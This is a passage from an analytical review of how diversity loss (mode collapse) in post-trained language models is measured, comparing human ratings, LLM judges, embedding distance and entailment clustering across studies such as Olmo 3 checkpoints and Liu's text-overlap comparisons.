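The two annotator groups' majority votes had a correlation of 0.90, so the judges agreed with the first group about as well as a second group of people did. The exception is creative writing, where embeddings did better than two of the three judges. Annotators also agreed with each other least on creative writing, on 74% of labels compared with 99% for questions with many right answers.

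The NoveltyBench classifier's correlation of 0.13 with human judgements is weak evidence against it, because with 15 pairs the true correlation could lie anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.6. The correlation can also be low for a fairly accurate classifier if nearly all the pairs have the same label. Suppose people call 13 pairs different and two the same, and a classifier agrees on 11 of the 13 and one of the two. It is correct on 80% of the pairs, but its correlation with people is only 0.29.

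Several features of the study may have favored the judges. Jain and colleagues made two of every three pairs by asking GPT-4o for the kind of variation that suits the task, which is also what the judges look for. They trained the annotators on eight examples whose labels all the judges had agreed with. All the answers came from GPT-4o and were shorter than the median for their type of task, so the results may not hold for other models or long answers. The study also didn't test standard entailment clustering.

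A judge can label pairs accurately and still miscount the different answers in a set. Jain and colleagues count different answers by applying the linking rule to sets of five. If a judge wrongly matched 5% of pairs of different answers, and its errors were independent, it would sort five different answers into too few groups about 40% of the time.

They left mathematics out of the results because several annotators couldn't follow the solutions. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) covers mathematics with 80 pairs of correct solutions to 20 problems. Its 17 annotators had degrees in engineering-related fields and judged whether the two solutions in a pair used the same underlying approach. Each pair received two labels, which agreed 80% of the time, and its researchers resolved the disagreements.

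How good 80% agreement is depends on the share of pairs that annotators call the same. If they call half of the pairs the same, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and Cohen's kappa would be 0.60. If they call 80% of the pairs the same, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa only 0.38.

### Language models in place of raters

Human ratings are expensive, so some researchers check a language model's ratings against a few human judgments and then use the model's ratings as the standard for everything else. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) compares 12 diversity measures this way, none of which used an NLI model. The task was to write sensible sentences that contain a few given words, such as "dog", "walk" and "park".

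When the researchers asked GPT-4o which of two sets was more diverse, it chose the second set 87% of the time, even though the order was randomized. They therefore had it score each set separately from 1 to 5, and averaged five scores. On 70 pairs of sets, its preferences matched those of five trained annotators 80.6% of the time on average. The annotators agreed moderately with each other (Fleiss' kappa of 0.45). If the annotators chose the first and second sets about equally often, two annotators agreed on roughly 73% of pairs, which is less often than GPT-4o agreed with the average annotator.

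GPT-4o's preferences then served as the standard for the 12 measures. On sentences by GPT-4 Turbo, the best embedding measure, a version of the Vendi score, agreed with GPT-4o on 80.7% of pairs. Self-BLEU agreed on only 48.4%, which is about chance. These figures don't show how often the measures agree with people. If a measure and a person each agree with GPT-4o on 81% of pairs, and their disagreements with it are unrelated, they will agree with each other on only about 69%.

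Most of Self-BLEU's disagreements with GPT-4o involved poor sentences. The two agreed on 73.5% of pairs when the sentences were good, but on only 27.6% when the sentences were nonsensical or had their words shuffled. GPT-4o was instructed not to count nonsense as diversity, which partly explains the lower figure. The comparison between GPT-4o and human judges used only good sentences, so it doesn't show whether people would agree with GPT-4o about the poor ones.

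*Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a training method called DQO, includes a smaller check. For 18 prompts, people and GPT-4o-mini each scored how strongly they considered DQO's responses more diverse than a baseline model's. The paper describes the two sets of scores as highly correlated, but the published scores have a Pearson correlation of only 0.41, with a 95% interval from about −0.07 to 0.74.

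People and GPT-4o-mini both judged DQO more diverse on 16 of the 18 prompts. This supports GPT-4o-mini's judgment of which model is more diverse overall. It is only weak evidence that GPT-4o-mini is accurate on individual prompts, because a judge that always chose DQO would have agreed with people just as often.

Language models may be more reliable on narrower tasks. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) used a language model to label the genre, style and tone of individual stories, and measured how many of the possible labels appeared in each set of stories. The model's labels had 89.9% agreement with people's labels, close to the 91.6% agreement between people. This supports the labels, but two stories with the same genre, style and tone can still have different plots.

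### Poor answers and diversity ratings

In a study published in October 2026, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos used three methods to train Llama 3.1 8B to write more varied stories: DQO, a version of DPO called DDPO, and their own method, DivLM. Three people rated the quality and diversity of sets of five stories for 30 prompts. The automatic figures in this table come from a larger test with 100 prompts.

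| Training method | Quality, rated by people (1–5) | Diversity, rated by people (1–5) | Embedding distance (rescaled to 0–1) | Complete stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQO | 4.01 | 2.82 | 0.135 | 98.3% |
| DDPO | 1.79 | 2.95 | 0.236 | 1.7% |
| DivLM | 4.02 | 3.87 | 0.226 | 98.5% |

DDPO's stories score slightly higher than DivLM's on embedding distance, but people rated DivLM's stories almost a point more diverse. Almost none of DDPO's stories were complete. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suggest that people may be reluctant to give a high diversity rating to a set of poor stories, even if the stories differ.

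Tevet and Berant found the same tendency in a pilot study, so they had raters first score the quality of one answer and then told them to ignore quality when judging diversity. But another possible explanation for the ratings of DDPO's stories is that broken or unfinished texts had scattered embeddings without telling different stories, in which case people were right to rate them lower. Comparing sets of similar quality would help separate the two explanations.

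Either effect could distort a comparison between a base model and its assistant. If the base model writes worse answers and people rate them as less diverse for that reason, human ratings will understate how much variety post-training removed. Embedding measures can overstate it. In the study by Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, a score based on embedding distance rose from 26.8 for ordinary sentences to 42.0 for nonsensical ones. A researcher could reduce both problems by removing incoherent answers from both models before anyone rates them, and reporting how many were removed.

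### Are people a sound standard?

People agree about diversity often enough to identify a bad measure, but not always often enough to decide a close comparison. In the study by Jain and colleagues, annotators agreed on 90% of labels, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so two people who agree on 90% of pairs will disagree on four or five of them. A few disagreements can change the number of groups, so two careful readers may count different numbers of distinct answers in the same set.

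Changing the instructions had little effect in two of these studies. Jain and colleagues gave definitions to half of their annotators, but this barely changed the majority votes. In Tevet and Berant's content test, asking about diversity of content instead of diversity in general changed the correlations by at most 0.04, so people seem to think of content without being told to.

Raters had more trouble judging wording separately from content. When Tevet and Berant asked them only about variety of wording, their ratings still had a correlation of 0.56 with whether a set had varied content, although both types of set were supposed to vary equally in wording. Some of this correlation may reflect a real difference in wording, since distinct-*n* was also higher for the sets with varied content. But distinct-*n* had a correlation of only 0.34, so the raters were probably also responding to content.

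None of these studies asked people to judge mutual entailment. People may see no meaningful difference between two answers that aren't mutually entailing, such as "Nairobi" and "Nairobi, the capital of Kenya". If an entailment-based count disagrees with people, the NLI model's labels may be wrong, or they may be correct under a definition of equivalence that people don't use. To find out which, researchers could ask people both whether two answers differ meaningfully and whether each entails the other.

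None of these studies compares mutual-entailment clusters with how people group long answers from post-trained models. The closest evidence comes from answers of a few words, one-sentence replies, and the single problem-solving steps that Tan and colleagues clustered, all of which have less room for incidental detail.

A study that filled this gap would need answers from both a base model and its assistant. For each prompt, several people would sort ten answers from each model into clusters without knowing which model wrote them. The program's error would be its cluster count minus the people's average count. The program's comparison of the two models is sound as long as this error is about the same for both. If the error typically varies by about two clusters from prompt to prompt, a study with 100 prompts could measure the difference between the two models' average errors to within about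 half a cluster.

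## What entailment measures show across post-training stages

In 2023, Kirk and colleagues published an early comparison of training stages that included an entailment measure. They studied versions of LLaMA 7B trained to summarize Reddit posts. After RLHF, variety fell, mainly among summaries of the same post, as measured by the expectation-adjusted distinct score (EAD) and mean embedding distance. The NLI diversity score did not differ meaningfully between models, either within or across posts, and they concluded that all their models were similarly diverse "in a logical sense".

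That conclusion depends on how they used the NLI model, because they gave it single sentences sampled from the summaries. If two summaries consist of the same three sentences, none of which entails another, a random sentence from each will match only a third of the time. The pair will look mostly neutral although the summaries are identical, so a score built this way can fall only a little when a model starts to repeat itself.

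The diversity test also left out the base model, so it can't show what SFT had already removed. In initial tests on general instructions instead of summaries, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences on any measure. They suspected that the measures suit short outputs and that the greater length of RLHF answers distorts the scores. Their evidence that RLHF narrows a model therefore comes from word and embedding measures on summarization, not from entailment.

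Kirk and colleagues also found that the diversity of summaries of the same post fell further when they raised the penalty for leaving the starting model. This is hard to reconcile with the formula for the ideal RLHF solution, which implies that a stronger penalty should preserve more of the starting model's variety.

### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

In April 2026, Karouzos and colleagues published a much broader comparison, covering the 7-billion-parameter base version of Olmo 3 and 12 models trained from it. Three belong to the Think line, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and three to the Instruct line, which answers directly. Both lines go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks with checkable answers. The other six, called RL-Zero, are trained with RL directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO.

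The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, most with 500 prompts, and removed the Think models' reasoning before scoring. Averaged over the tasks, mean embedding distance fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 for the final Think model and 0.11 for the final Instruct model. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, out of a maximum of 16. Lexical diversity, measured by EAD, was higher for both final models than for the base model on nine of the 12 tasks that don't involve code.

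The next table shows how much embedding distance each stage removed or restored, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Retained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero (average of six) | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93 |

SFT for the Instruct line started from the Think SFT model rather than the base model, so the −38 is a net figure. Training on the Think data removed 62% of the base model's diversity, and further SFT on the Instruct data restored some of it. The recovery was almost complete on TruthfulQA, where embedding distance fell from 0.353 to 0.119 after training on the Think data and rose to 0.327 after training on the Instruct data.

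Karouzos and colleagues attribute the contrast to the training data. The Think examples came from only two teacher models, while the Instruct examples came from a wider range of sources. This explanation is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in format and content, and the comparison covers one model family at one size.

The NLI score covers only the 12 tasks without code. This table averages the published figures for those tasks.

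| Checkpoint | Mean embedding distance | NLI diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.33 | 1.03 |
| Think after SFT | 0.13 | 0.95 |
| Think after DPO | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| Think after RL | 0.12 | 0.93 |
| Instruct after SFT | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Instruct after DPO | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Instruct after RL | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| RL-Zero (average of six) | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Embedding distance fell by more than 60% in both lines, but the NLI score fell by 9% in the Think line and 16% in the Instruct line. The measures also moved in opposite directions at some stages. In the Think line, DPO lowered embedding distance slightly and raised the NLI score, and RL did the reverse. After SFT, the Instruct model was clearly more diverse than the Think model by embedding distance but scored slightly lower on the NLI measure.

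The averages hide large differences between tasks. XSum contains news articles to summarize, PRISM contains conversations about contested values, and GSM8K contains school-level math problems.

| Task | Embedding distance: base, Think, Instruct | NLI score: base, Think, Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Story writing | 0.54, 0.20, 0.20 | 1.16, 1.12, 1.02 |
| PRISM | 0.41, 0.09, 0.09 | 1.09, 1.04, 0.95 |
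| TruthfulQA | 0.35, 0.08, 0.12 | 0.97, 0.99, 0.90 |
| XSum | 0.45, 0.09, 0.08 | 1.09, 0.89, 0.72 |
| GSM8K | 0.17, 0.05, 0.08 | 1.08, 0.70, 0.73 |

On GSM8K and XSum, both measures show that post-training narrowed the answers. On the other three tasks, embedding distance fell by more than 60% while the NLI score barely changed, especially in the Think line.

### Did the NLI score miss a collapse?

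Karouzos and colleagues conclude that post-trained models still make logically distinct claims. If they are right, the answers have become closer in subject and emphasis but are still different answers. The answers may also have collapsed into the same claims without the NLI score detecting it.

The score may plausibly have missed a collapse in diversity because of how it pairs sentences. To give the NLI model single sentences, it matches the first sentence of one answer with the first sentence of another, the second with the second, and so on. If two answers are identical except that one opens with "Good question!", every later sentence is matched with the wrong one, and the pair looks neutral.

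The final Think model solves 93% of GSM8K problems, so at least 86% of answer pairs reach the same result. If the NLI model had compared only the results, the score would have been below 0.3, even if all the remaining pairs counted as contradictions. The score was 0.70, so most of it must come from how the Think model writes out its solutions or from mismatched sentences. The fall from 1.08 to 0.70 may be close to the largest fall this measure could show on such a task. A fall of a few hundredths on other tasks isn't good evidence that little changed.

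Another experiment supports the NLI score. Karouzos and colleagues made the final Think model answer without its reasoning, which lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 93% to 75% and on algebra problems from 77% to 49%. Embedding distance hardly changed on either task, but the NLI score rose from 0.70 to 0.87 on GSM8K and from 0.73 to 0.91 on algebra. The researchers attribute the rise to the model giving a variety of wrong answers. If so, the NLI score reflected a real difference that embedding distance did not, although a change in how the model lays out its solutions could also account for part of the rise.

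For open-ended answers, a score near 1 is hard to interpret. As with the answers about banning cars, a model that only says "yes" or "no" can score as high as one that makes a new point each time. The low embedding distance on TruthfulQA doesn't rule out the first case, because embedding models are poor at detecting denials. The published scores combine entailment and contradiction into one number, so readers can't tell these cases apart. Reporting the two separately would help.

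The result on TruthfulQA also depends on temperature. The base model's NLI score was 0.97 at the temperature of 0.6 used throughout the study, but 1.10 at its recommended setting of 1.0. The Think model's score of 0.99 is slightly above the first figure but below the second. Averaged over all 15 tasks, temperature mattered less, changing the base model's NLI score by about 3% and its embedding distance by 11%.

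On PRISM, the final Think and Instruct models have almost the same embedding distance, but only the Think model's NLI score is above 1, which means that contradiction outweighs entailment. An assistant could produce this pattern by presenting different sides of a contested question in different answers, or by simply being inconsistent. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which explanation is correct.

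The scores above 1 on story writing are weaker evidence of variety than they seem. If the heroine is a baker in one story and a sailor in another, the stories don't contradict each other, because they are about different people. An NLI model trained on pairs of sentences about the same scene may still label the pair a contradiction. Ten versions of one plot with different names and jobs could therefore score above 1.

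Entailment supports the other evidence of narrowing on math problems and news summaries. The NLI score can't rule out a collapse on stories and opinions, where only someone who reads the answers can tell whether they differ in ways that matter.

### Base and post-trained models compared by text overlap

Liu's comparisons between training stages in *The Alignment Tax* come closer to the cluster count because they form clusters, but they all group answers by how much text they share rather than by entailment. The table gives results for ten answers to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions. Zephyr and Tulu 3 are openly released assistants whose developers also published the models from earlier training stages.

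| Checkpoint | Single-cluster rate | Average count | Equally likely answers that would give this count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0% | 9.26 | 58 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 28.5% | 3.58 | 4 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.0% | 9.28 | 60 |
| The same after SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 | 30 |
| The same after SFT and DPO (Zephyr) | 4.0% | 8.01 | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.0% | 9.46 | 80 |
| The same after Tulu 3's SFT | 0.0% | 9.02 | 43 |
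| The same after SFT, DPO and RL (Tulu 3) | 0.5% | 9.31 | 62 |

The last column, which isn't from the study, estimates the number of possible answers from each average. It uses the formula for the expected number of different answers in ten draws and assumes that every question has the same number of equally likely answers. Real answers aren't equally likely, so the figures are only a guide. In the Zephyr line, the fall of 0.65 clusters after SFT corresponds to a halving of the number of possible answers.

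Qwen3-14B has by far the largest fall in clusters. Entailment would probably still show at least part of this fall, because Liu's NLI models found only about five clusters in the post-trained model's answers. If they also found about nine in the base model's answers, the fall would be around four clusters instead of 5.7, but this is a guess without entailment counts for the base model.

Different sampling settings don't explain the gap either. When Liu lowered the post-trained model's temperature or excluded its least likely tokens, the single-cluster rate stayed between 28.5% and 33.5%.

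Answer length matters much more. The main experiments cut answers off at 40 tokens. Liu raised this limit for the post-trained Qwen model on the first 50 questions.

| Limit | Average length | Average count | Single-cluster rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens | 27 words | 3.02 | 32% |
| 100 tokens | 69 words | 7.46 | 10% |
| 200 tokens | 115 words | 8.30 | 8% |

With longer answers, the post-trained model's count comes close to the base model's. Liu accepts that part of the change is mechanical, because longer answers tend to share a smaller fraction of their text, but argues that the remaining 8% (four questions) is a real effect of alignment. The paper also says five questions have a single cluster at all three lengths, which can't be right if only four have one at 200 tokens.

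The longer answers aren't necessarily more diverse. Many may differ only in supporting details, and strict entailment would probably put those in separate clusters too. The large gap between the Qwen models is therefore a finding about answers of roughly one or two sentences.

Liu also compares assistants from other families with the Qwen base model, which is the wrong reference. A difference between a Llama assistant and a Qwen base model could come from the family, the size or the pretraining data. The average count was 7.27 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 7.87 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, both below the Qwen base model's 9.26, and Liu takes this as confirmation that alignment is the cause. A better reference for the Mistral assistant is its own base model, which had a count of 9.28 in the table.

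### Is DPO the cause?

According to Liu, comparing the stages "localizes the cause to DPO, not SFT". The single-cluster rate in the Zephyr line seems to support this, as it rose from 0 of 200 questions to 3 (1.5%) after SFT and 8 (4%) after DPO. But the increase from 3 to 8 is too small to rule out chance. An exact paired test gives a *p*-value between 0.06 and 0.23, depending on how many of the 3 questions were also among the 8.

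The average count across all 200 questions fell by similar amounts in the two stages, 0.65 after SFT and 0.62 after DPO. Liu reports that both drops are statistically significant. When the count is converted to a number of equally likely answers, the SFT drop looks larger, from 60 to 30, compared with 30 to 20 for DPO.

The claim about DPO fits Tulu 3 even less well. The count fell from 9.46 in the base model to 9.02 after SFT, then rose to 9.31 in the final model, which wasn't significantly different from the base model's count. The final model had gone through both DPO and RL, so either could have produced the rise. Liu concludes that the severity of the problem depends on the training recipe, which summarizes these results better than the claim about DPO does.

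Qwen3-14B is the only model in the table with a large collapse, and public checkpoints can't show which post-training stage caused it because the developers haven't released an SFT-only version. Even if DPO caused most of the small change in Zephyr, that wouldn't show what caused the much larger one in Qwen.

The Olmo 3 results include both patterns on the questions Liu used. On TruthfulQA, the Think line lost 66% of the base model's embedding distance at SFT and 13% at DPO. The Instruct line had lost a net 8% after SFT and lost another 48% at DPO. A model that has already narrowed has less variety left to lose, so the size of the DPO step depends partly on what SFT did. DPO can also increase diversity. On GSM8K, it raised the Instruct line's embedding distance by 21% of the base model's, and RL then removed 37%.

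SFT can also widen a model's answers. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four post-trained models on people's answers to three large social surveys. For three of the four models, two answers from the same model before this training were typically 1.6 to 2.9 times as likely to match as two people's answers. With enough survey data, the ratio for all four came close to 1. Their mathematical analysis also led them to conclude that SFT has no built-in tendency toward collapse and moves a model toward the diversity of its training data.

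Researchers have disagreed about the roles of these stages. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued there was no strong reason to expect more mode collapse from RLHF than from ordinary fine-tuning. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured the diversity of next-token predictions and of whole outputs separately, and found that SFT and reward-based training affected them differently. The stage that appears responsible for a loss of diversity can therefore depend on which kind of diversity a study measures.

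The evidence supports a narrower claim than Liu's. DPO reduces diversity in some training recipes, but SFT on uniform examples can reduce it as much or more.

### Entropy over features of stories

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (May 2026) computes semantic entropy from labels instead of entailment, which avoids having to decide whether two whole stories mean the same thing. Base and post-trained models wrote stories beginning with "Once upon a time", and a language model judge gave each story a one-word label for each of eight features, such as the main character's name, the location, the genre and the narrative structure. The semantic entropy is the entropy of each feature's labels, averaged over the eight features.

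Averaging entropy over the eight features handles renamed stories much better than entailment does. If a model tells one story ten times and changes only the heroine's name each time, strict entailment gives 2.30 nats, the maximum entropy for ten answers. Only one of the eight features varies, so the average is 2.30/8, or 0.29 nats. A researcher can also check each feature separately to see whether post-training narrowed the settings, the genres or only the names.

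The labels can introduce their own errors. If the judge writes "forest" for one story and "woods" for another, the entropy rises although the setting is the same. A single word also captures little of a plot. All the stories were written for one kind of prompt, so the results may not hold for other creative writing, let alone for factual questions.

The study compared four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and four sizes of Llama 3, from 1 to 70 billion. The post-trained models were substantially less diverse than their base models. Story diversity increased with size among base models but decreased with size among post-trained models. Zhang and colleagues had first reported this pattern with NoveltyBench. Asking a post-trained model to brainstorm first, or to write several different stories in one reply, didn't make it as diverse as its base model. The only exception to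 the pattern with size was Llama 3, whose diversity stayed about constant across sizes when it wrote several stories in one reply.

The released assistants had been through more than SFT, so comparing them with their base models can't separate the effects of each stage. But the researchers also trained their own models with SFT alone. Diversity fell as they added fine-tuning examples, and models that fit the fine-tuning data more closely told less varied stories. Preference optimization therefore isn't necessary for this kind of narrowing.

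They also tested a remedy, which was to put a short description of each document's content in front of it during pretraining. The SFT data also included such descriptions, but the model wasn't trained to predict them. This was meant to preserve the variety of content it had learned in pretraining. On the story task, the remedy closed about 85% of the diversity gap between a 2.5-billion-parameter base model and its fine-tuned version. It would be surprising for such a targeted change in training to reverse most of the narrowing if the narrowing were only an artifact of the judge's labels.

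None of these four comparisons applies mutual-entailment clustering to the base, SFT and preference-optimized versions of one model. Doing so on Liu's six Zephyr and Tulu 3 checkpoints would take little compute. With ten answers to each of 200 questions, it would require at most 108,000 runs of a small NLI model. Most of the work would be checking by hand whether the NLI model is equally accurate on answers from each stage.

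## Other explanations for a falling cluster count

Checking the NLI model by hand on answers from a base model and its assistant may confirm that the cluster count fell. Premise 5, that only narrowing explains the fall, could still be false. Post-training also removes mistakes, changes the length and layout of answers, and teaches the model when to refuse. Any of these can change the count without making a good answer rarer.

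### Wrong and incoherent answers

Errors tend to raise the count because a question usually has more possible wrong answers than right ones. Suppose a question has three correct answers, which the base model gives equally often, and half of the model's replies are errors that never repeat. Ten samples would form about 7.5 clusters on average, five of them errors. If post-training removed the errors and left the three correct answers equally likely, the average would fall to 2.95.

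A researcher can test this explanation by measuring variety among the correct answers alone. Karouzos and colleagues did so with embedding distance on six tasks that a program can grade: three in math, two in programming (MBPP and HumanEval), and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format. On GSM8K, for example, the distance fell by 0.094 among all answers and by 0.061 among correct ones, so 65% of the fall remained when incorrect answers were excluded. This table shows the same calculation for the base model and the final Instruct model, alongside the shares given in the paper's text.

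| Task | Base: all, correct | Instruct: all, correct | Share remaining, from these distances | Share remaining, from the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349, 0.333 | 0.154, 0.155 | 91% | 83.4% |
| Algebra | 0.146, 0.119 | 0.057, 0.057 | 70% | 57–64% (all math) |
| GSM8K | 0.172, 0.135 | 0.078, 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% (all math) |
| Geometry | 0.198, 0.145 | 0.101, 0.087 | 60% | 57–64% (all math) |
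| MBPP | 0.291, 0.196 | 0.069, 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
| HumanEval | 0.411, 0.123 | 0.093, 0.091 | 10% | Under 10% |

The two sets of figures disagree most on MBPP. The text may have given the share that comes from removing errors, since 38% and 62% add up to 100%. The structural distance between correct programs also suggests substantial narrowing on MBPP, where it fell from 0.93 to 0.69. On HumanEval it stayed at 0.59.

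The HumanEval result is less certain than it looks. In one table in the paper, an average of 18% of the base model's attempts are correct, but in another, the model solves only 14% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. These figures can't both be right under the same scoring, because the average success rate per attempt can't exceed the share of problems solved at least once.

Filtering also leaves the two models with different numbers of answers. On GSM8K, the base model gave about 8.5 correct answers in 16 and the final Think model about 15. The cluster count depends on the number of answers, while average distance doesn't. In the example with three possible correct answers, the base model's correct answers form about 2.5 clusters and the assistant's 2.95, even though neither model favors any of the three. Comparing equal numbers of correct answers would fix this.

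The models also need to be compared on the same problems. Karouzos and colleagues could measure distance only on problems where a model had at least two correct answers. This excludes more of the hard problems for the base model than for the assistant. If easy problems allow fewer different solutions, the exclusion would make the base model look less varied than it is.

Comparing models with equal accuracy also holds quality constant. The Think model without its reasoning and a model trained with RL directly from the base model each solved about 49% of the algebra problems. The distance among correct answers was 0.055 for the first and 0.119 for the second, so the removal of errors can't explain that difference.

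False variety is harder to exclude in stories and conversations because they have no correct answers to check against. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, had copies of a language model talk to each other without a set topic. They tried 13 ways to make the conversations more varied, and only reinforcement learning that rewarded diversity significantly increased the embedding distance between separate conversations. In the transcripts, these conversations had degenerated into repetitive and often nonsensical text that differed from one conversation to the next. An entailment model would probably put each of them in its own cluster, so the cluster count would rise too.

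Nonsense doesn't always raise embedding distance. When Kong and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 2, the vocabulary of one model, Phi-4, grew about 36-fold, but the embedding distance between its conversations fell from 0.45 to 0.02. One possible reason is that jumbled text has similar embeddings whatever words it contains. The study didn't compare base models with their assistants, but its result is a reason to read a sample of the answers before treating a higher score as useful variety.

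### Several answers in one

The cluster count may also fall because an assistant puts into one reply what a base model spreads over several. In the earlier example about banning cars, the base model's replies split evenly between "yes" and "no", which gives two clusters. An assistant that presents both sides in all ten replies may produce only one cluster, even though someone who asks once learns more from the assistant.

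Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that this and the removal of poor answers explain most of the apparent loss of diversity. The title describes a shift from distributional pluralism, where a model gives different views in separate answers, to Overton pluralism, where a single answer presents the range of reasonable views.

Researchers compared the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 with its chat version on 434 contested yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended ones, sampling five answers to each. On the contested questions, the average answer grew from 37 words in the base version to 412 in the chat version. The average vocabulary overlap between two answers to the same question rose from 0.17 to 0.36, which on its own would suggest a loss of variety.

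To find out what had disappeared, Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how helpful each base answer was and how fully a chat answer covered its information. Base answers with content missing from the chat answer tended to be unhelpful. GPT-4 also sorted the answers to the contested questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most base answers took one side, while the chat model answered "both" much more often and varied less between samples.

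An early abstract of *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* describes the change as a shift "rather than an overall reduction in response diversity". The evidence doesn't fully support this. A short answer from the base model that makes one valid but unusual point could get a low helpfulness score for lacking detail, and the loss of that point would then count as harmless. Lake and colleagues acknowledge that word overlap and GPT-4's ratings are imperfect measures, and that they tested only English questions and models of up to 7 billion parameters.

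The later results from Olmo 3 support part of their argument. Karouzos and colleagues cite them as holding that the loss is only quality control, and conclude that this view and the opposing one are each partly right, to a degree that depends on the task. But their comparison of correct answers doesn't test whether answers combine several points, because an answer can be correct whether it contains one point or six.

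Counting the different points made across all the answers would test whether a fall in the cluster count reflects lost content. Suppose a base model's ten answers about banning cars each make one point, with six different points among them, and the assistant makes all six points in every answer. The cluster count falls from six to one, but the number of different points stays at six. If the assistant instead makes the same three of those points in every answer, the cluster count also falls to one, but half the points are lost.

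Combining several answers into one response can't explain a falling cluster count when the user wants a single item, such as one African capital or one short story. Even where it does explain the fall, everyone who asks may get the same points with the same emphasis.

### Longer answers can hide a collapse

Mutual entailment requires each answer to support everything in the other, so longer answers have more chances to fail. Suppose two answers have the same main point, and each detail in one has an 80% chance of having support in the other. If each answer has *d* details and the chances are independent, the answers match with probability

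0.8^(2*d*).

With one detail in each answer, this is 64%, and ten answers with the same main point form about 2.6 clusters under the first-member rule. With five details in each, this falls to 11%, and the ten answers form about seven clusters. Details in real answers aren't independent, but extra detail alone could still hide a collapse onto one main point.

A short limit on answer length can lower the cluster count, because it leaves mostly the openings of the answers to compare. In Liu's length test with the post-trained Qwen3-14B, the single-cluster rate by text overlap was 32% at 40 tokens and 8% at 200 tokens.

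Liu also reports a larger test, in which the single-cluster rate, measured with embeddings, falls from 79% at 40 tokens to 33.5% at 200. The model changes in this comparison as well as the length. The 33.5% comes from Mistral-7B-Instruct, while the 79% comes from an earlier experiment whose other figures match those of Qwen3-14B. Liu also gives the length for the 79% as 40 tokens in one table and 100 in another.

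Length may still have caused much of the fall. In a separate test with the same embedding model and cut-off, Mistral had a single-cluster rate of 78% on 50 questions, but the description doesn't state the length limit. Liu also contrasts the 33.5% with the earlier 8% at 200 tokens and concludes that the effect holds at a larger scale. But the 8% comes from Qwen and a different clustering method, so comparing the two figures can't show what happens when the number of questions grows.

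Karouzos and colleagues argue that length doesn't explain their results because tasks with similar answer lengths had different levels of diversity. Answers averaged 137 words on GSM8K and 142 on TruthfulQA, but the average embedding distances were 0.128 and 0.262. This shows that the task matters, but not what happens when a model gives longer answers to the same question, which is the relevant comparison for post-training.

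The most direct control is to ask every model for one short answer and exclude replies that the length limit cuts off. For tasks that need long answers, researchers can extract the main points, cluster those, and report the cluster count at several lengths.

### Sampling settings

A lower temperature makes all models more repetitive, but some more than others. The next table shows this for two models that each have two one-token answers.

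| Share of the main answer at temperature 1 | Share at temperature 0.6 | Single-cluster rate for ten answers at temperature 1 | Single-cluster rate at temperature 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66% | 1% | 2% |
| 90% | 97.5% | 35% | 78% |

The two models' single-cluster rates differ by 34 percentage points at temperature 1 and by 76 points at temperature 0.6, although neither model has changed. Using the same temperature for a base model and its assistant is therefore not enough to make the size of the gap meaningful. Temperature 1 is a natural choice for studying what the models learned, because it samples from their probabilities without rescaling them.

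Many systems also use nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen value, called top-*p*. A lower top-*p* removes more of the unlikely tokens. In the temperature check by Karouzos and colleagues, the base model's embedding distance changed by only 11%, but top-*p* also differed, from 0.95 at temperature 0.6 to 0.7 at temperature 1.0. The lower top-*p* probably offset some of the variety that the higher temperature added, so the 11% likely understates the effect of temperature alone.

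Liu varied the temperature for a post-trained model on 50 questions, with five answers to each. The single-cluster rate fell from 62% at a temperature of 0.3 to 38% at 1.5. If a study sampled an assistant at 0.3 and its base model at 1.0, part of the difference between them could therefore be due to temperature rather than training.

### Templates, reasoning and refusals

Chat templates add special markers around the user's message and the model's reply. A base model usually gets a plain prompt, so comparing it with a post-trained model often means changing the format too. Karouzos and colleagues cite *The Price of Format* (Yun et al., 2025) for the finding that these templates themselves reduce diversity.

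In the Llama 2 study, Lake and colleagues prompted the base model with instructions for a helpful assistant and three example conversations. Without any training, this raised the overlap between its answers from 0.17 to 0.23 on the contested questions and from 0.11 to 0.24 on the open-ended ones. These increases are about a third and over half, respectively, of the difference between the base and chat models. The examples also made the answers much longer, which may have contributed to the increases.

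Removing a model's written reasoning is another change of format. It increased the diversity of summaries in the figures Karouzos and colleagues published, which contradicts their conclusion that it doesn't restore diversity on any task. On Reddit posts, the final Think model's embedding distance rose from 0.161 to 0.323 when it answered without reasoning, close to the base model's 0.353. On one set of news articles, the distance rose from 0.091 to 0.220, compared with 0.279 for the base model.

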